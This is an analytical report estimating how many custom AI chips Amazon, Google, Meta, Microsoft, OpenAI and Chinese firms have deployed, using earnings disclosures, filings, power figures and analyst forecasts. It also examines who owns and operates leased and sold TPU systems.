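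Claude models run on more than one million Trainium2 chips, according to Schultz in *How Amazon became one of the world's top chip companies*, which Amazon published after its July 2026 results. A million would be 71% of a fleet of 1.4 million, which fits Epoch AI's range for Anthropic, but the fleet had probably grown by then, so the statement doesn't settle the matter. The most likely explanation is that Epoch AI underestimated Rainier's share and somewhat overestimated the number of chips at its campuses.

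### What "landed" means

Amazon's figure also needs interpreting. Chief executive Andy Jassy told investors that the company had landed "over 1.4 million" chips, according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*, so the total was probably between 1.4 and 1.5 million. Converge Digest reported the same chips as "deployed", which sounds as if they were all running.

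Epoch AI leans towards that reading because Amazon called Trainium2 "fully subscribed", meaning that customers had taken all of it. But customers reserve Amazon's chips long before they can use them. On its April earnings call, Amazon said that Trainium3 was nearly fully subscribed, although it had only started shipping that year, and that much of Trainium4 was reserved about 18 months before broad availability. "Fully subscribed" is therefore weak evidence that chips were running, and "landed" more naturally means that they had arrived.

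Amazon listed the figure among its recent highlights, not in its results for the quarter, so it probably gives the total as of February 5, not December 31. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon was receiving 25,000 Trainium2 chips a week in late 2025. At that rate, 125,000 chips would have arrived in the five weeks between those dates, so if "landed" meant delivered, the total at the end of 2025 was nearer 1.3 million.

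If Amazon was instead counting running chips, the estimate of deliveries should be higher. If chips took 13 weeks to start up after delivery, all those delivered by December 31 would be running by the end of March, eight weeks after the announcement. At the same weekly rate, 1.6 million would have been delivered by the end of 2025. Epoch AI keeps 1.4 million as its central estimate and suggests a margin of perhaps 10%, which is reasonable, although a long start-up delay would put the total outside that margin.

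### The forecast from packaging orders

Morgan Stanley's forecast was much more accurate than Epoch AI's first estimate and came a year earlier. In February 2025, the bank used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast that 1.1 million Trainium2 chips would be made that year.

Comparing this with Amazon's total requires a figure for 2024. Using Epoch AI's 300,000 would make the test partly circular, because that figure is about 20% of Amazon's own total. The 2024 figure can instead come from SemiAnalysis, which estimated that Trainium2 production in 2025 was about four times that of 2024. If 1.1 million were made in 2025, about 275,000 were made in 2024, for a total of about 1.375 million.

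If chips are sold eight weeks after packaging, as Epoch AI assumes, about 60,000 of those packaged in December would not have reached Amazon by February 5. That leaves 1.31 million, 6% below Amazon's figure.

Morgan Stanley's forecast had an advantage over the campus method because TSMC's allocations covered every Trainium2 chip, wherever Amazon installed it. Morgan Stanley didn't have to guess how many were at sites nobody had photographed. But one good forecast doesn't prove that packaging orders are always the better guide. If Amazon had changed its orders during the year, even perfect knowledge of the February 2025 allocations would have produced a bad forecast.

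### A second disclosure, and a third

Amazon's later statements combine different types of chips. In its April results, Amazon (2026) reported receiving more than 2.1 million AI chips over the previous 12 months, more than half of them Trainium. That implies more than 1.05 million Trainium chips across all generations.

This is another check on Epoch AI's two totals. Its revised timeline implies about 890,000 Trainium2 chips from April to December 2025. If Amazon received another 325,000 Trainium chips in the next three months, matching its quarterly average in late 2025, the 12-month total was about 1.2 million, or 58% of the 2.1 million. That is consistent with "more than half". Scaling the same timeline to a fleet of 2.5 million would give almost 2.2 million Trainium chips in 12 months, which exceeds 2.1 million even before counting the Nvidia GPUs that Amazon was also buying.

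On the October 29 earnings call, Jassy said Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). At that rate, Amazon would install about 2.25 million chips a year, or 560,000 a quarter. Jassy was referring to AI accelerators in general, according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, so the count includes Nvidia's chips.

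The October rate is only 7% above the total reported in April, although Amazon expected to spend 72% more on capital projects in 2026 than in 2025. Chips that Amazon buys for unfinished buildings don't yet count as installed, which could explain part of the difference. Newer chips also cost more and are more powerful. A Trainium3 has 1.9 times the rated computing power of a Trainium2, so Amazon could nearly double the computing power it adds each year while installing the same number of chips.

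### Trainium3 and the older chips

Amazon does not appear to have published a count of Trainium3 chips. It made the chip generally available in December 2025, but Jassy had said that October to expect "much fuller volumes" in early 2026, according to Constellation Research's *AWS re:Invent 2025 to feature Trainium3, scaling secure AI agents* (2025). In Amazon's shareholder letter the following spring, he wrote that the chip had just begun shipping at the start of 2026. Morgan Stanley had forecast in February 2025 that there would be 180,000 Trainium3 chips that year. The late start doesn't quite refute that forecast, because TSMC could have packaged some of the chips in late 2025 for delivery in 2026. Epoch AI leaves Trainium3 out of its estimates and says its Amazon total may be too low as a result.

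At Amazon's re:Invent conference in December 2026, AWS chief executive Matt Garman said that Amazon planned to deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over two years, Haranas reported. If Amazon was already installing them at that rate, 1 million a year, about 1.25 million of the chips in Jassy's October figure were other accelerators, presumably nearly all Trainium. That would be around 310,000 a quarter. If Amazon had stopped installing Trainium2 by then, the Trainium chips would all be Trainium3. This is only a rough estimate, because it combines a plan for the next two years with a remark about the present.

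Amazon also raised its expectations for Trainium4. In February it promised six times Trainium3's performance at 4-bit precision. By December it was promising ten times the computing power, according to 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026). Converting Trainium4 into H100e requires its 8-bit rating, which may have improved by a different amount.

Estimates of the number of pre-Trainium2 chips in 2024 differ by a factor of five. A SemiAnalysis chart shows 2024 production of Trainium1 and Inferentia together at about 14% of all Trainium2 production through 2025, which implies about 200,000 chips. Omdia, another research firm, estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips of all kinds in 2024. Subtracting 300,000 Trainium2 chips leaves 1 million older chips.

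The dispute affects the chip count much more than total computing power, because a Trainium1 or Inferentia2 chip is only about 30% as powerful as a Trainium2. Alongside 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, 200,000 older ones would make up 13% of the fleet and 4% of its computing power, while a million would make up 42% and 18%.

### Clusters, gigawatts and capital spending

The table lists the kinds of figure Amazon publishes, roughly from the most useful for a Trainium count to the least.

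| Kind of figure | Example | What outsiders would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Total for one chip | 1.4 million Trainium2 landed | The exact date, and whether the chips were running |
| Total for several chips | 2.1 million AI chips landed in 12 months | The split between Trainium and Nvidia, and between generations |
| Cluster size | More than 500,000 Trainium2 in Project Rainier | The number of chips elsewhere |
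| Power | Up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium for Anthropic | Power per chip, chip generation and delivery dates |
| Revenue run rate | Over $25 billion for the chips business | Trainium's share, and revenue per chip |
| Capital spending | About $220 billion in 2026 | The share spent on Trainium |

The size of a cluster gives a lower limit on the owner's fleet if it counts only chips already installed. When Amazon launched Rainier in October 2025, it reported nearly 500,000 chips in its results, while Constellation Research described a cluster of "up to 1 million". Anyone who mistook the planned size for the current one would have roughly doubled the count.

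Power figures are harder to convert into chip counts. Jassy wrote in the shareholder letter that AWS added 3.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025. If all of that had gone to the 2.1 million AI chips that landed in the 12 months to April 2026, each would have had about 1.9 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. But AWS also runs ordinary servers, so the true figure per chip was probably lower. Anthropic's 5 gigawatts would support 2.7 million chips at 1.9 kilowatts each, or 5 million at 1 kilowatt. The agreement is for "up to" 5 gigawatts and includes future generations of chips, whose power use outsiders don't know. OpenAI has committed to another 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, which starts to come online in 2027.

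It is hard to estimate the number of Trainium chips from Amazon's capital spending because they account for so little of it. At SemiAnalysis's estimated cost of $4,000 each, the 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that Epoch AI assigns to 2025 would have cost $4.4 billion. Amazon spent $128 billion on capital projects that year, including warehouses, robots and satellites. Buying twice as many Trainium2 chips would have raised that total by about 3%. Amazon CEO Andy Jassy also wrote that AWS pays for land, power, buildings, chips and other equipment 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers, so one year's spending can pay for computing capacity that opens the next year.

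### Why $25 billion doesn't convert into chips

Amazon (2026) announced in July that its chips business had passed a revenue run rate of $25 billion, which is revenue from a recent period scaled up to a full year. It was still giving the same figure in December. Dividing revenue by revenue per chip works reasonably well for estimating TPU numbers from Broadcom's revenue, but several pieces of information needed to do the same for Amazon are missing.

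Trainium is only part of the business total, which also covers Graviton (Amazon's general-purpose processor) and Nitro (which handles networking, storage and security in Amazon's servers). Amazon has not published how much each contributes.

Amazon's February announcement gives a rough range for Trainium's run rate. Trainium and Graviton together had a run rate of over $10 billion and were at least doubling each year. Graviton alone was a multibillion-dollar business growing by more than 50% a year, according to CRN's *Amazon Q4 Earnings*. If the total was exactly $10 billion, the combined growth 100% and Graviton's growth 50%, the two chips had a combined run rate of $5 billion a year earlier. Graviton accounted for at most all of that, so by February it had reached at most $7.5 billion, which leaves at least $2.5 billion for Trainium. If "multibillion" means at least $2 billion for Graviton,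 Trainium's share was at most $8 billion. Even with these simplifying assumptions, the upper bound is more than three times the lower.

The definition of the run rate also changed, as April's total included Nitro, which Amazon had not mentioned in February. The April figure was over $20 billion, apparently double February's "over $10 billion", but Jassy put first-quarter growth at nearly 40%. That rate implies about $14 billion for the previous quarter, which is also "over $10 billion", so rounding could explain part of the difference. Reading the two figures as a doubling of Trainium would badly overstate its growth.

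Even an exact revenue figure for Trainium would measure rental income, because Amazon has so far earned money from its chips only by renting them out through its cloud. Revenue in 2026 therefore includes rent from chips delivered in 2024 but nothing from chips waiting in a warehouse. If Trainium brings in between $8 billion and $17 billion of the $25 billion, and each chip earns between $0.50 and $1 for every hour of the year, the fleet could be anywhere from 0.9 million to 3.9 million chips. Those hourly rents are only illustrative, since large customers negotiate their own prices and Amazon does not publish what Anthropic pays.

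Jassy also estimated that the chips business would have a run rate of about $50 billion if it sold everything it produced in a year, as Nvidia does. This figure measures new production rather than the whole fleet, but it is still hard to convert into a chip count because it combines the three product lines and depends on prices that no customer had paid. It may become easier to interpret once Amazon sells Trainium outside its own cloud.

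Amazon's other large figures are even less suitable for estimating Trainium. AWS's AI business also passed a $25 billion run rate in July, but that includes revenue from renting out Nvidia GPUs. Adding it to the chips figure would count Trainium rentals twice. In April, Amazon had over $225 billion in revenue commitments for Trainium alone, but customers will pay that money over several years, much of it for chips that Amazon hasn't made yet.

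### What Google withholds

Google publishes the specifications of its TPUs, when customers can rent them and how many fit in a pod, but not how many pods it has or how many TPUs it has received. An Ironwood superpod, the largest system a customer can use, has 9,216 chips, but Google could have ten superpods or a hundred.

Google's capital spending is no more helpful than Amazon's for estimating chip counts. Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought more than $51 billion of property and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, D'Innocenzio reported. Epoch AI's estimate of $12 billion for TPUs in 2025 was about 13% of that year's capital spending. The same share of $51 billion would be $6.6 billion, enough for 550,000 Ironwoods at Epoch AI's median price. A 20% share would be $10.2 billion, enough for 850,000.

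Epoch AI's TPU count is not necessarily as far off as its Trainium estimate was. Epoch AI had to guess what fraction of Trainium2 chips was at Rainier, and under its assumptions the share could be anywhere from 42% to 77%. Estimates of Google's 2025 spending with Broadcom vary only from $11 billion to $13 billion. The price per chip is the weaker part of the TPU calculation, and a total from Google would test it. If Google announced that it had received 4 million TPUs in fiscal 2025 instead of the estimated 2.8 million, $12 billion of spending would mean an average price of $3,000, and Epoch AI would have to lower its $4,300 estimate by about 30%.

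## What can be known about MTIA, Maia and other chips that public datasets omit?

Public estimates of AI chips leave out several in-house programmes. Epoch AI tracks sales of chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, a Chinese designer, but not Meta's MTIA or Microsoft's Maia. It notes that Meta and Microsoft produce far fewer chips than Google and Amazon. Its data on chip owners end in the fourth quarter of 2025, before Meta committed to more than a gigawatt of its own chips, Microsoft began using Maia 200, and OpenAI's first chip began shipping, all in 2026.

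### Why Meta had to publish its spending

Outsiders know what Meta pays Broadcom because Meta has to disclose certain transactions involving its directors. In February 2024, Meta (2024) announced that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, would join its board. A US securities rule, eCFR's *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons*, requires a listed company to describe any transaction over $120,000 in which a director has a material interest, and to give the approximate amount. The rule exempts directors whose only role at the other company is a board seat, but this doesn't cover Tan because he is Broadcom's chief executive.

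Meta's spending with Broadcom rose from about $500 million in 2023 to about $987 million in 2024 and about $2.3 billion in 2025. The 2023 figure comes from a filing described in *Meta adds exec from key chip partner to board*, a Reuters story reprinted by Marianas Variety. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) lists the 2025 figure under "Related Party Transactions".

These disclosures will probably end soon. Tan retired from the board on May 27, 2026, according to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) AGM 2026 summary* (2026). The rule covers anyone who was a director at any time since the start of the company's last fiscal year, so Meta's proxy statement in spring 2027 should still report what it paid in 2026. Payments made in 2027, when Meta plans to deploy two new generations of MTIA in large numbers, would no longer fall under the rule.

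### How many chips did the money buy?

Outsiders can estimate Meta's chip count from its payments to Broadcom, as they do for Google, but neither the share spent on accelerators nor the price per chip is public. According to the proxy statement, Meta buys Broadcom's components "directly and indirectly" and also pays for design, development and engineering. Broadcom's components include networking chips, which Meta may buy inside switches built by other manufacturers. Design work may also account for a large part of the 2025 total, because Meta was developing four MTIA generations at once.

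The table assumes that accelerators accounted for 40% to 90% of the spending. For the older MTIA 100 and 200, it uses Epoch AI's price range for Google's v5e, which is also mainly an inference chip. The MTIA 300 must cost much more. It has 216 gigabytes of HBM, according to Wccftech's *Meta ‘Sprays Out’ Four MTIA AI Chips in Two Years*. Google's Ironwood has 192 gigabytes, and Epoch AI prices it at about $12,000. The table uses $10,000 for the MTIA 300 because it has one compute die, while Ironwood has two.

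| Year and chip | Paid to Broadcom | Assumed price per chip | Fewest chips | Most chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, older MTIA | $500 million | $2,000–3,500 | 57,000 | 225,000 |
| 2024, older MTIA | $987 million | $2,000–3,500 | 113,000 | 444,000 |
| 2025, if all older MTIA | $2.3 billion | $2,000–3,500 | 263,000 | 1,035,000 |
| 2025, if all MTIA 300 | $2.3 billion | $10,000 | 92,000 | 207,000 |

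If Meta bought only older chips in 2025, the three-year total is between 430,000 and 1.7 million. If it bought only MTIA 300s that year, the total is between 260,000 and 880,000.

Meta's statements favour the lower range. In March 2026, Meta (2026) said it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips, which implies fewer than a million. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) describes operating that many in production, so these chips were running and not just delivered. Meta had paid Broadcom about $3.8 billion by the end of 2025, or at least $3,800 per deployed chip. That is more than the highest price assumed for the older chips, so Meta must have spent a good deal on other things, bought more expensive chips, or had many chips waiting to be installed.

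If Meta buys the memory itself, Broadcom might charge only about half as much for an MTIA 300, so the same money would buy about twice as many chips.

Packaging data cannot narrow the range much either. The CoWoS wafers that Epoch AI could not assign to a designer in 2025 were enough for at most about 1.7 million large accelerators. But Tom's Hardware reports that Meta moved to CoWoS with the MTIA 300 series, which suggests its older chips did not use it. If so, that limit does not apply to the older chips, and they would not account for the large gap between the CoWoS wafers JP Morgan counted for Broadcom in 2024 and the smaller number Epoch AI counted for Google.

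An upper limit on the fleet's computing power is easier to estimate. According to Meta, the MTIA 400 has "400% higher" 8-bit performance than the 300, or five times as much. The 400 performs 6,000 trillion operations per second, so the 300 performs 1,200 trillion and counts as 0.61 H100e. Even if all 880,000 chips in the higher estimate were MTIA 300s, they would provide about 530,000 H100e, compared with about 920,000 from Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. The real MTIA total was probably much lower, since many of the chips were older models.

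Epoch AI was therefore right that Meta's programme was smaller in 2025, although the gap with Amazon was narrower when measured by spending. Meta paid Broadcom about half of the $4.4 billion that Amazon's Trainium2 chips cost that year.

### A correction to the TPU estimate

Meta's $2.3 billion also affects the estimate of Google's TPUs, because Epoch AI's estimate for Google leaves only about $1 billion of Broadcom's $13 billion in fiscal 2025 accelerator revenue for Meta and all other customers.

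If all of Meta's payments were for accelerators, Google could have spent at most $10.7 billion. At the average price of $4,300, that would buy 2.5 million TPUs instead of 2.8 million. Meta more likely bought a mixture of products. If accelerators made up 65% of its payments, the same share as in Broadcom's AI revenue, Meta spent $1.5 billion on them. Google's maximum would then be $11.5 billion, or about 2.7 million TPUs.

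The comparison is approximate because Broadcom's fiscal year ended two months before Meta's. Meta's spending was growing quickly, so its total for Broadcom's fiscal year was probably somewhat lower. Purchases by Broadcom's other accelerator customers would have the opposite effect, leaving less for Google. Reducing the TPU count by 5% to 10% seems reasonable, and that adjustment is small compared with the uncertainty about TPU prices.

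### Which MTIA chips exist yet?

Meta's March roadmap covers four new generations of MTIA chips. The MTIA 300 was already in production. Meta had finished lab testing of the 400 and was preparing to deploy it. It scheduled the 450 for mass deployment in early 2027 and the 500 for later that year.

News reports use codenames instead. *Meta readies Iris chip, locks in supply for push to 14 gigawatts* (Wang, 2026) identifies the chip due to enter production in September 2026 as "Iris". The chip had passed six weeks of testing without major problems. The News International's *Meta to double AI compute to 14 gigawatts by 2027* (2026) calls it the fourth MTIA generation, which would make it the MTIA 400 if the count starts at the MTIA 100. That also fits Meta's timetable. The same outlet later called the MTIA 450, or "Arke", the third generation, apparently counting from the 300. An inventory that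 relied on generation numbers could easily record one chip as two.

If Iris is the MTIA 400, few of the chips were probably running by early December, because they take roughly ten weeks to go from wafer to sale and Meta then needs time to install them.

Once the new chips arrive, counting racks will give a reasonable chip count but a poor estimate of computing power. A rack holds 72 MTIA 400s, and Meta designed the 450 and 500 to fit the same racks. Replacing 400s with 500s would raise the rack's 8-bit performance by two thirds without changing the number of chips. Counting dies would be worse, because the 300 has one compute die, the 400 has two and the 500 has four.

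### What does a gigawatt buy?

In April 2026, Meta and Broadcom announced a commitment to chips that would provide more than 1 gigawatt of computing capacity, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Broadcom Deepen Ties on Chips; Tan Departs Meta Board* (2026). Converting this into chips requires the power used by each one:

chips = total power ÷ (power per chip module × overhead)

The overhead covers the rest of the server, the network and cooling. It is 1 if the gigawatt refers only to the accelerators. If the gigawatt covers the whole data centre, 1.4 is plausible and 2 is cautious. The table takes module power for MTIA from Wccftech and for Microsoft's Maia 200 from Tom's Hardware. The MTIA 450's H100e figure is inferred from the performance ratios Meta gives between its chips, assuming that 8-bit work runs twice as fast as 16-bit work.

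| Chip | Power per module | Chips per gigawatt, overhead 1 | Overhead 1.4 | Overhead 2 | H100e per gigawatt, overhead 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | 800 W | 1,250,000 | 893,000 | 625,000 | 0.5 million |
| MTIA 400 | 1,200 W | 833,000 | 595,000 | 417,000 | 1.8 million |
| MTIA 450 | 1,400 W | 714,000 | 510,000 | 357,000 | 1.8 million |
| MTIA 500 | 1,700 W | 588,000 | 420,000 | 294,000 | 2.1 million |
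| Maia 200 | 750 W | 1,333,000 | 952,000 | 667,000 | 2.4 million |

One gigawatt of MTIA could be anywhere from 294,000 to 1.25 million chips. Excluding the MTIA 300, which is already in production and probably not the main chip in a new agreement, narrows the range to 294,000 to 833,000. Total computing power depends much less on which chip is used. At an overhead of 1.4, the MTIA 400, 450 and 500 all provide about 2 million H100e per gigawatt, because the newer chips use more electricity but also do more computation.

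A dataset that omitted MTIA in 2027 could miss a programme comparable to Trainium. Amazon's statements suggest that it was installing roughly 310,000 of its own chips a quarter in late 2026, or 1.24 million a year. If these are all Trainium3, a year's installations provide about 1.6 million H100e. A gigawatt of MTIA 400s or 500s installed over one year would contain fewer than half as many chips but have more rated computing power. However, Meta may take longer than a year to install that much, and Amazon is also expanding.

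Meta expects to have 14 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2027, roughly double what it had before. That total includes the Nvidia and AMD processors it buys as well as its own MTIA chips. The gigawatt Meta has promised with Broadcom is about 7% of it. Tom's Hardware reports that Meta also agreed in February to buy "millions" of AI chips from Nvidia.

### Maia and OpenAI's chip

Much less information is available about Microsoft's chips. Its first, Maia 100, was reportedly designed more for image processing than for generative AI. Tom's Hardware reported that Maia 200 was delayed by about six months, partly because changes OpenAI requested made the design unstable in simulation and partly because of staff turnover. The Des Moines deployment shows that Maia 200 works in production, but not whether Microsoft has ten thousand of the chips or several hundred thousand.

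Marvell, Microsoft's design partner on Maia, does not reveal the chip's volumes either, because it reports Maia together with many other products. No Marvell executive is known to have held a Microsoft board seat that would force a disclosure like Meta's. Memory supply sets only a loose upper limit, since the HBM that Epoch AI could not assign in 2025 would have been enough for about a million Maia 200s if Microsoft had received all of it.

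Even a fairly small Maia fleet would add substantial computing power. A hundred thousand Maia 200s would provide about 253,000 H100e, equivalent to about 380,000 Trainium2 chips. Microsoft says that Maia 200 delivers 30% more performance per dollar than the best other hardware it owns, which gives it a reason to buy many. But its chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that Microsoft will keep buying from Nvidia and AMD.

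OpenAI has announced a much larger number, but nearly all of it is in the future. In October 2025 it agreed with Broadcom to deploy 10 gigawatts of custom accelerators over several years, starting in the second half of 2026. If OpenAI's chips use about as much power as those in the table, 10 gigawatts would power 4 million to 10 million chips, assuming an overhead of 1.4. Shipments so far of Jalapeno, OpenAI's first chip, are probably a tiny fraction of that.

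Shipments also don't show that the chips are running. Millward reported that on Broadcom's September earnings call, Tan wondered whether customers would deploy chips "on a timely basis" after Broadcom shipped them. Tan gave this uncertainty as one reason for a cautious sales forecast.

Reports can also attribute orders to the wrong company. Many said OpenAI had placed a separate $10 billion order with Broadcom, until Broadcom's semiconductor president, Charlie Kawwas, joked on CNBC that OpenAI had not yet given him that purchase order. At $12,000 per chip, counting the order as OpenAI's would have added more than 800,000 accelerators to estimates of its fleet.

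The table separates the evidence for each programme.

| Programme | Running | Shipping or entering production | Promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta MTIA | Hundreds of thousands by March 2026 | Iris, probably the MTIA 400, from September 2026 | More than 1 gigawatt; MTIA 450 and 500 in 2027 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | Unknown number in Des Moines | Unknown number | No known total |
| OpenAI Jalapeno | Unknown number | First shipments by August 2026 | 10 gigawatts over several years |

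### Chinese cloud companies

Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance also develop AI chips for their own use. A global inventory has to include them, but Epoch AI's sales data cover only two Chinese designers, Huawei and Cambricon. Cambricon is comparatively easy to count because its annual report gives the number of units it makes and sells, though that number covers all its products. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's volumes from outside analysts' figures.

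The disclosures that help with American chips are mostly missing for Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance. Baidu and Alibaba have shares listed in New York, but the US rule on related-party transactions lets foreign companies follow different requirements. Such a disclosure would also help only if an insider had an interest in the chip supplier. ByteDance is privately owned and publishes no annual accounts.

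ByteDance's chips might still appear in American data, because Tom's Hardware lists the company among Broadcom's confirmed customers for custom accelerators. Broadcom's AI revenue would include sales of any chips ByteDance bought, and a count that did not subtract them would assign them to Google or another customer. Chips made in China are harder to trace because TSMC's wafer and packaging totals don't cover SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's Ascend 910C. Those totals would also omit any Baidu or Alibaba chips made there.

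The output of the Chinese designers that Epoch AI tracks gives some idea of how many chips could be missing. Huawei aimed to make 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, and Cambricon planned to triple its output to 500,000 chips. If the three cloud companies together made half as many as Cambricon planned, a global count would be short by 250,000 chips a year. The missing computing power would depend on which chips they were, which can't be determined from a single total for "Chinese AI chips".

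## Who holds the chips now that Google sells TPU systems?

Through 2025, an estimate of the number of TPUs was also an estimate of how many Google owned, because Google rented the chips to customers but kept ownership of them. In 2026, TPUs began moving to data centres that Google doesn't run, and some now belong to a company that buys them only to lease them out. As a result, even a good count of the TPUs made no longer shows who has them.

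### From renting to selling

Google has rented TPUs to cloud customers since 2018, and *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), the source for that date, describes the first large sale. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, would use about a million Ironwood TPUs, renting 600,000 through Google's cloud and buying the other 400,000 from Broadcom as finished racks worth about $10 billion. Google and Anthropic confirmed the deal's overall size, but the split is SemiAnalysis's own figure. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) repeated the split ten months later in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, but they also write for SemiAnalysis, so this isn't independent confirmation.

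Google had a practical reason to let TPUs be installed outside its own data centres. Patel and colleagues report that Google could not install them as fast as it wanted because it lacked sites with enough power, and that it can take three years to sign a contract with a new data centre supplier. Fluidstack, a small cloud company, would install and maintain Anthropic's racks in data centres supplied by two cryptocurrency miners, TeraWulf and Cipher Mining. Google has also promised to step in if Fluidstack can't pay its data centre rent, so Google carries some of the financial risk at sites it neither owns nor runs.

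In July 2026, Google's executives said TPUs were starting to become a hardware business (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). Google Cloud's second-quarter revenue included TPU sales to outside customers for the first time, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. In October, Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, called TPU system sales "a meaningful contributor" to third-quarter growth (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). Kurian also mentioned more than 100 significant TPU customers, but they start by renting TPUs in Google's cloud, so most may never have bought a system.

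Google is also supplying TPUs to other cloud companies. Former Google executive Benjamin Treynor Sloss runs one of them, Crux AI, which is a joint venture between Google and the investment firm Blackstone (ServerNews' *Crux AI будет строить ИИ ЦОД и продавать Google TPU всем желающим* (2026)). It plans several gigawatts of data centres, according to Darth Sahara's *Google и Blackstone запустили Crux AI* (2026). Older reports call it only "the Blackstone venture", so a list of TPU owners could easily include it twice.

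The other is Oracle, which will become the first rival cloud to offer TPUs in 2027 (Hale (2026), in *'The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute'*). The companies have not disclosed the capacity, the price or the TPU models, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026), so an inventory cannot yet count any chips from the deal.

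The best public figures for Google's total TPU system sales are forecasts. IEEE ComSoc reported that in August 2026 Morgan Stanley expected Google to sell 0.3 gigawatts of TPU systems in the second half of the year, 3.2 gigawatts in 2027 and 4.2 gigawatts in 2028. The bank forecast revenue of $84 billion in 2027 and $108 billion in 2028, or about $26 billion per gigawatt.

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt can power roughly 600,000 Ironwood chips, at about 1,700 watts for each chip and its share of the other computing equipment. At that rate, Morgan Stanley's forecast would equal 180,000 chips in late 2026, 1.9 million in 2027 and 2.5 million in 2028. If newer TPUs draw more power, the later numbers should be lower.

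The 2026 forecast fits Kurian's remark. At $26 billion per gigawatt, 0.3 gigawatts would bring in about $8 billion over two quarters, or an average of about $4 billion per quarter. Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue was $15.5 billion higher than a year earlier, so $4 billion would be about 25% of the increase.

### Designer, owner, operator and user

A TPU's designer, legal owner, site operator and user can now be four different parties. The site operator runs the building or the machines in it, and the user runs models on the chip. Google filled all four roles for the TPUs it used for its own Gemini models in 2024.

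In 2026 another kind of owner appeared. Epoch AI describes a company, AI XPV Platform, that borrows from investors to buy TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the $34.5 billion in lending for more than a gigawatt of TPUs. The table compares three TPUs that all run Claude.

| Role | Rented through Google's cloud | Bought in a rack | Leased from AI XPV |
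|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Google, with Broadcom | Google, with Broadcom | Google, with Broadcom |
| Legal owner | Google | Anthropic | AI XPV Platform |
| Site operator | Google | Fluidstack, in a data centre supplied by TeraWulf or Cipher | Depends on the site |
| User | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |

Anthropic may own far fewer than 400,000 TPUs. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). At $25,000 per chip, the price implied by the $10 billion deal, that would pay for fewer than 20,000 TPUs. Either most of the racks had not arrived by the end of June, or someone else was paying for them.

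The contracts support the second explanation for at least some of the racks. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and can pay the quarterly fees with up to $42 billion of interest-bearing notes instead of cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). So some of the 400,000 chips that Anthropic "bought" may belong to Broadcom or AI XPV. AI XPV's gigawatt may also include some of the 400,000, so adding the two could count some chips twice.

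The site operator can change too. The leased TPUs are reportedly going to New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana (Augment, *Anthropic's S-1*), and Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

Ownership can change without anyone moving a chip. Amazon reportedly planned to sell $8 billion of AI chips and lease them back (Deutscher, 2026, *Amazon to offload $8B worth of AI chips, lease them back*). At SemiAnalysis's estimated cost of $4,000 each, $8 billion would be 2 million Trainium2 chips, more than the 1.4 million Amazon had announced in February, so the sale probably includes other chips or whole systems. It would reduce Amazon's total in an inventory organised by legal owner, but not in one organised by site operator.

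### Why $10 billion of racks isn't 830,000 chips

Dividing the $10 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay by Epoch AI's median Ironwood price of about $12,000 gives

$10 billion ÷ $12,000 = 833,000 chips,

more than twice the 400,000 in the deal. The racks cost $25,000 per chip because they also contain ordinary processors, cables, cooling and networking. At $12,000 each, the chips account for only $4.8 billion of the $10 billion. Kurian described a TPU system as hardware, system software and compilers, assembled with optical networking, Haranas reported.

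Using a system price instead of a chip price fixes this error only if the system price is right. The table shows three calculated system prices, which assume 600,000 chips per gigawatt where the source gives only the power.

| Source of the figures | Amount | Chips | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, Anthropic's racks | $10 billion | 400,000 | $25,000 |
| Epoch AI, Anthropic's orders from Broadcom | $21 billion | about 600,000 | $35,000 |
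| Morgan Stanley, forecast for 2027 | $84 billion | about 1.9 million | $44,000 |

The second row assumes that the $21 billion of orders pays for the gigawatt Broadcom planned to deliver to Anthropic in 2026. The third row probably includes newer, more expensive chips and a profit for Google, which Morgan Stanley put at a 30% gross margin. A billion dollars of system revenue could therefore mean 40,000 or 23,000 chips.

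Broadcom's revenue has the same problem if it includes racks. Analysts at the bank Mizuho estimated that Broadcom would record $21 billion of AI revenue from Anthropic in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027, Tom's Hardware reported. At $12,000 per chip, $21 billion would be 1.75 million TPUs, almost three times the number that a gigawatt can run. Including that money in the revenue method without changing the price would overcount TPUs by more than a million.

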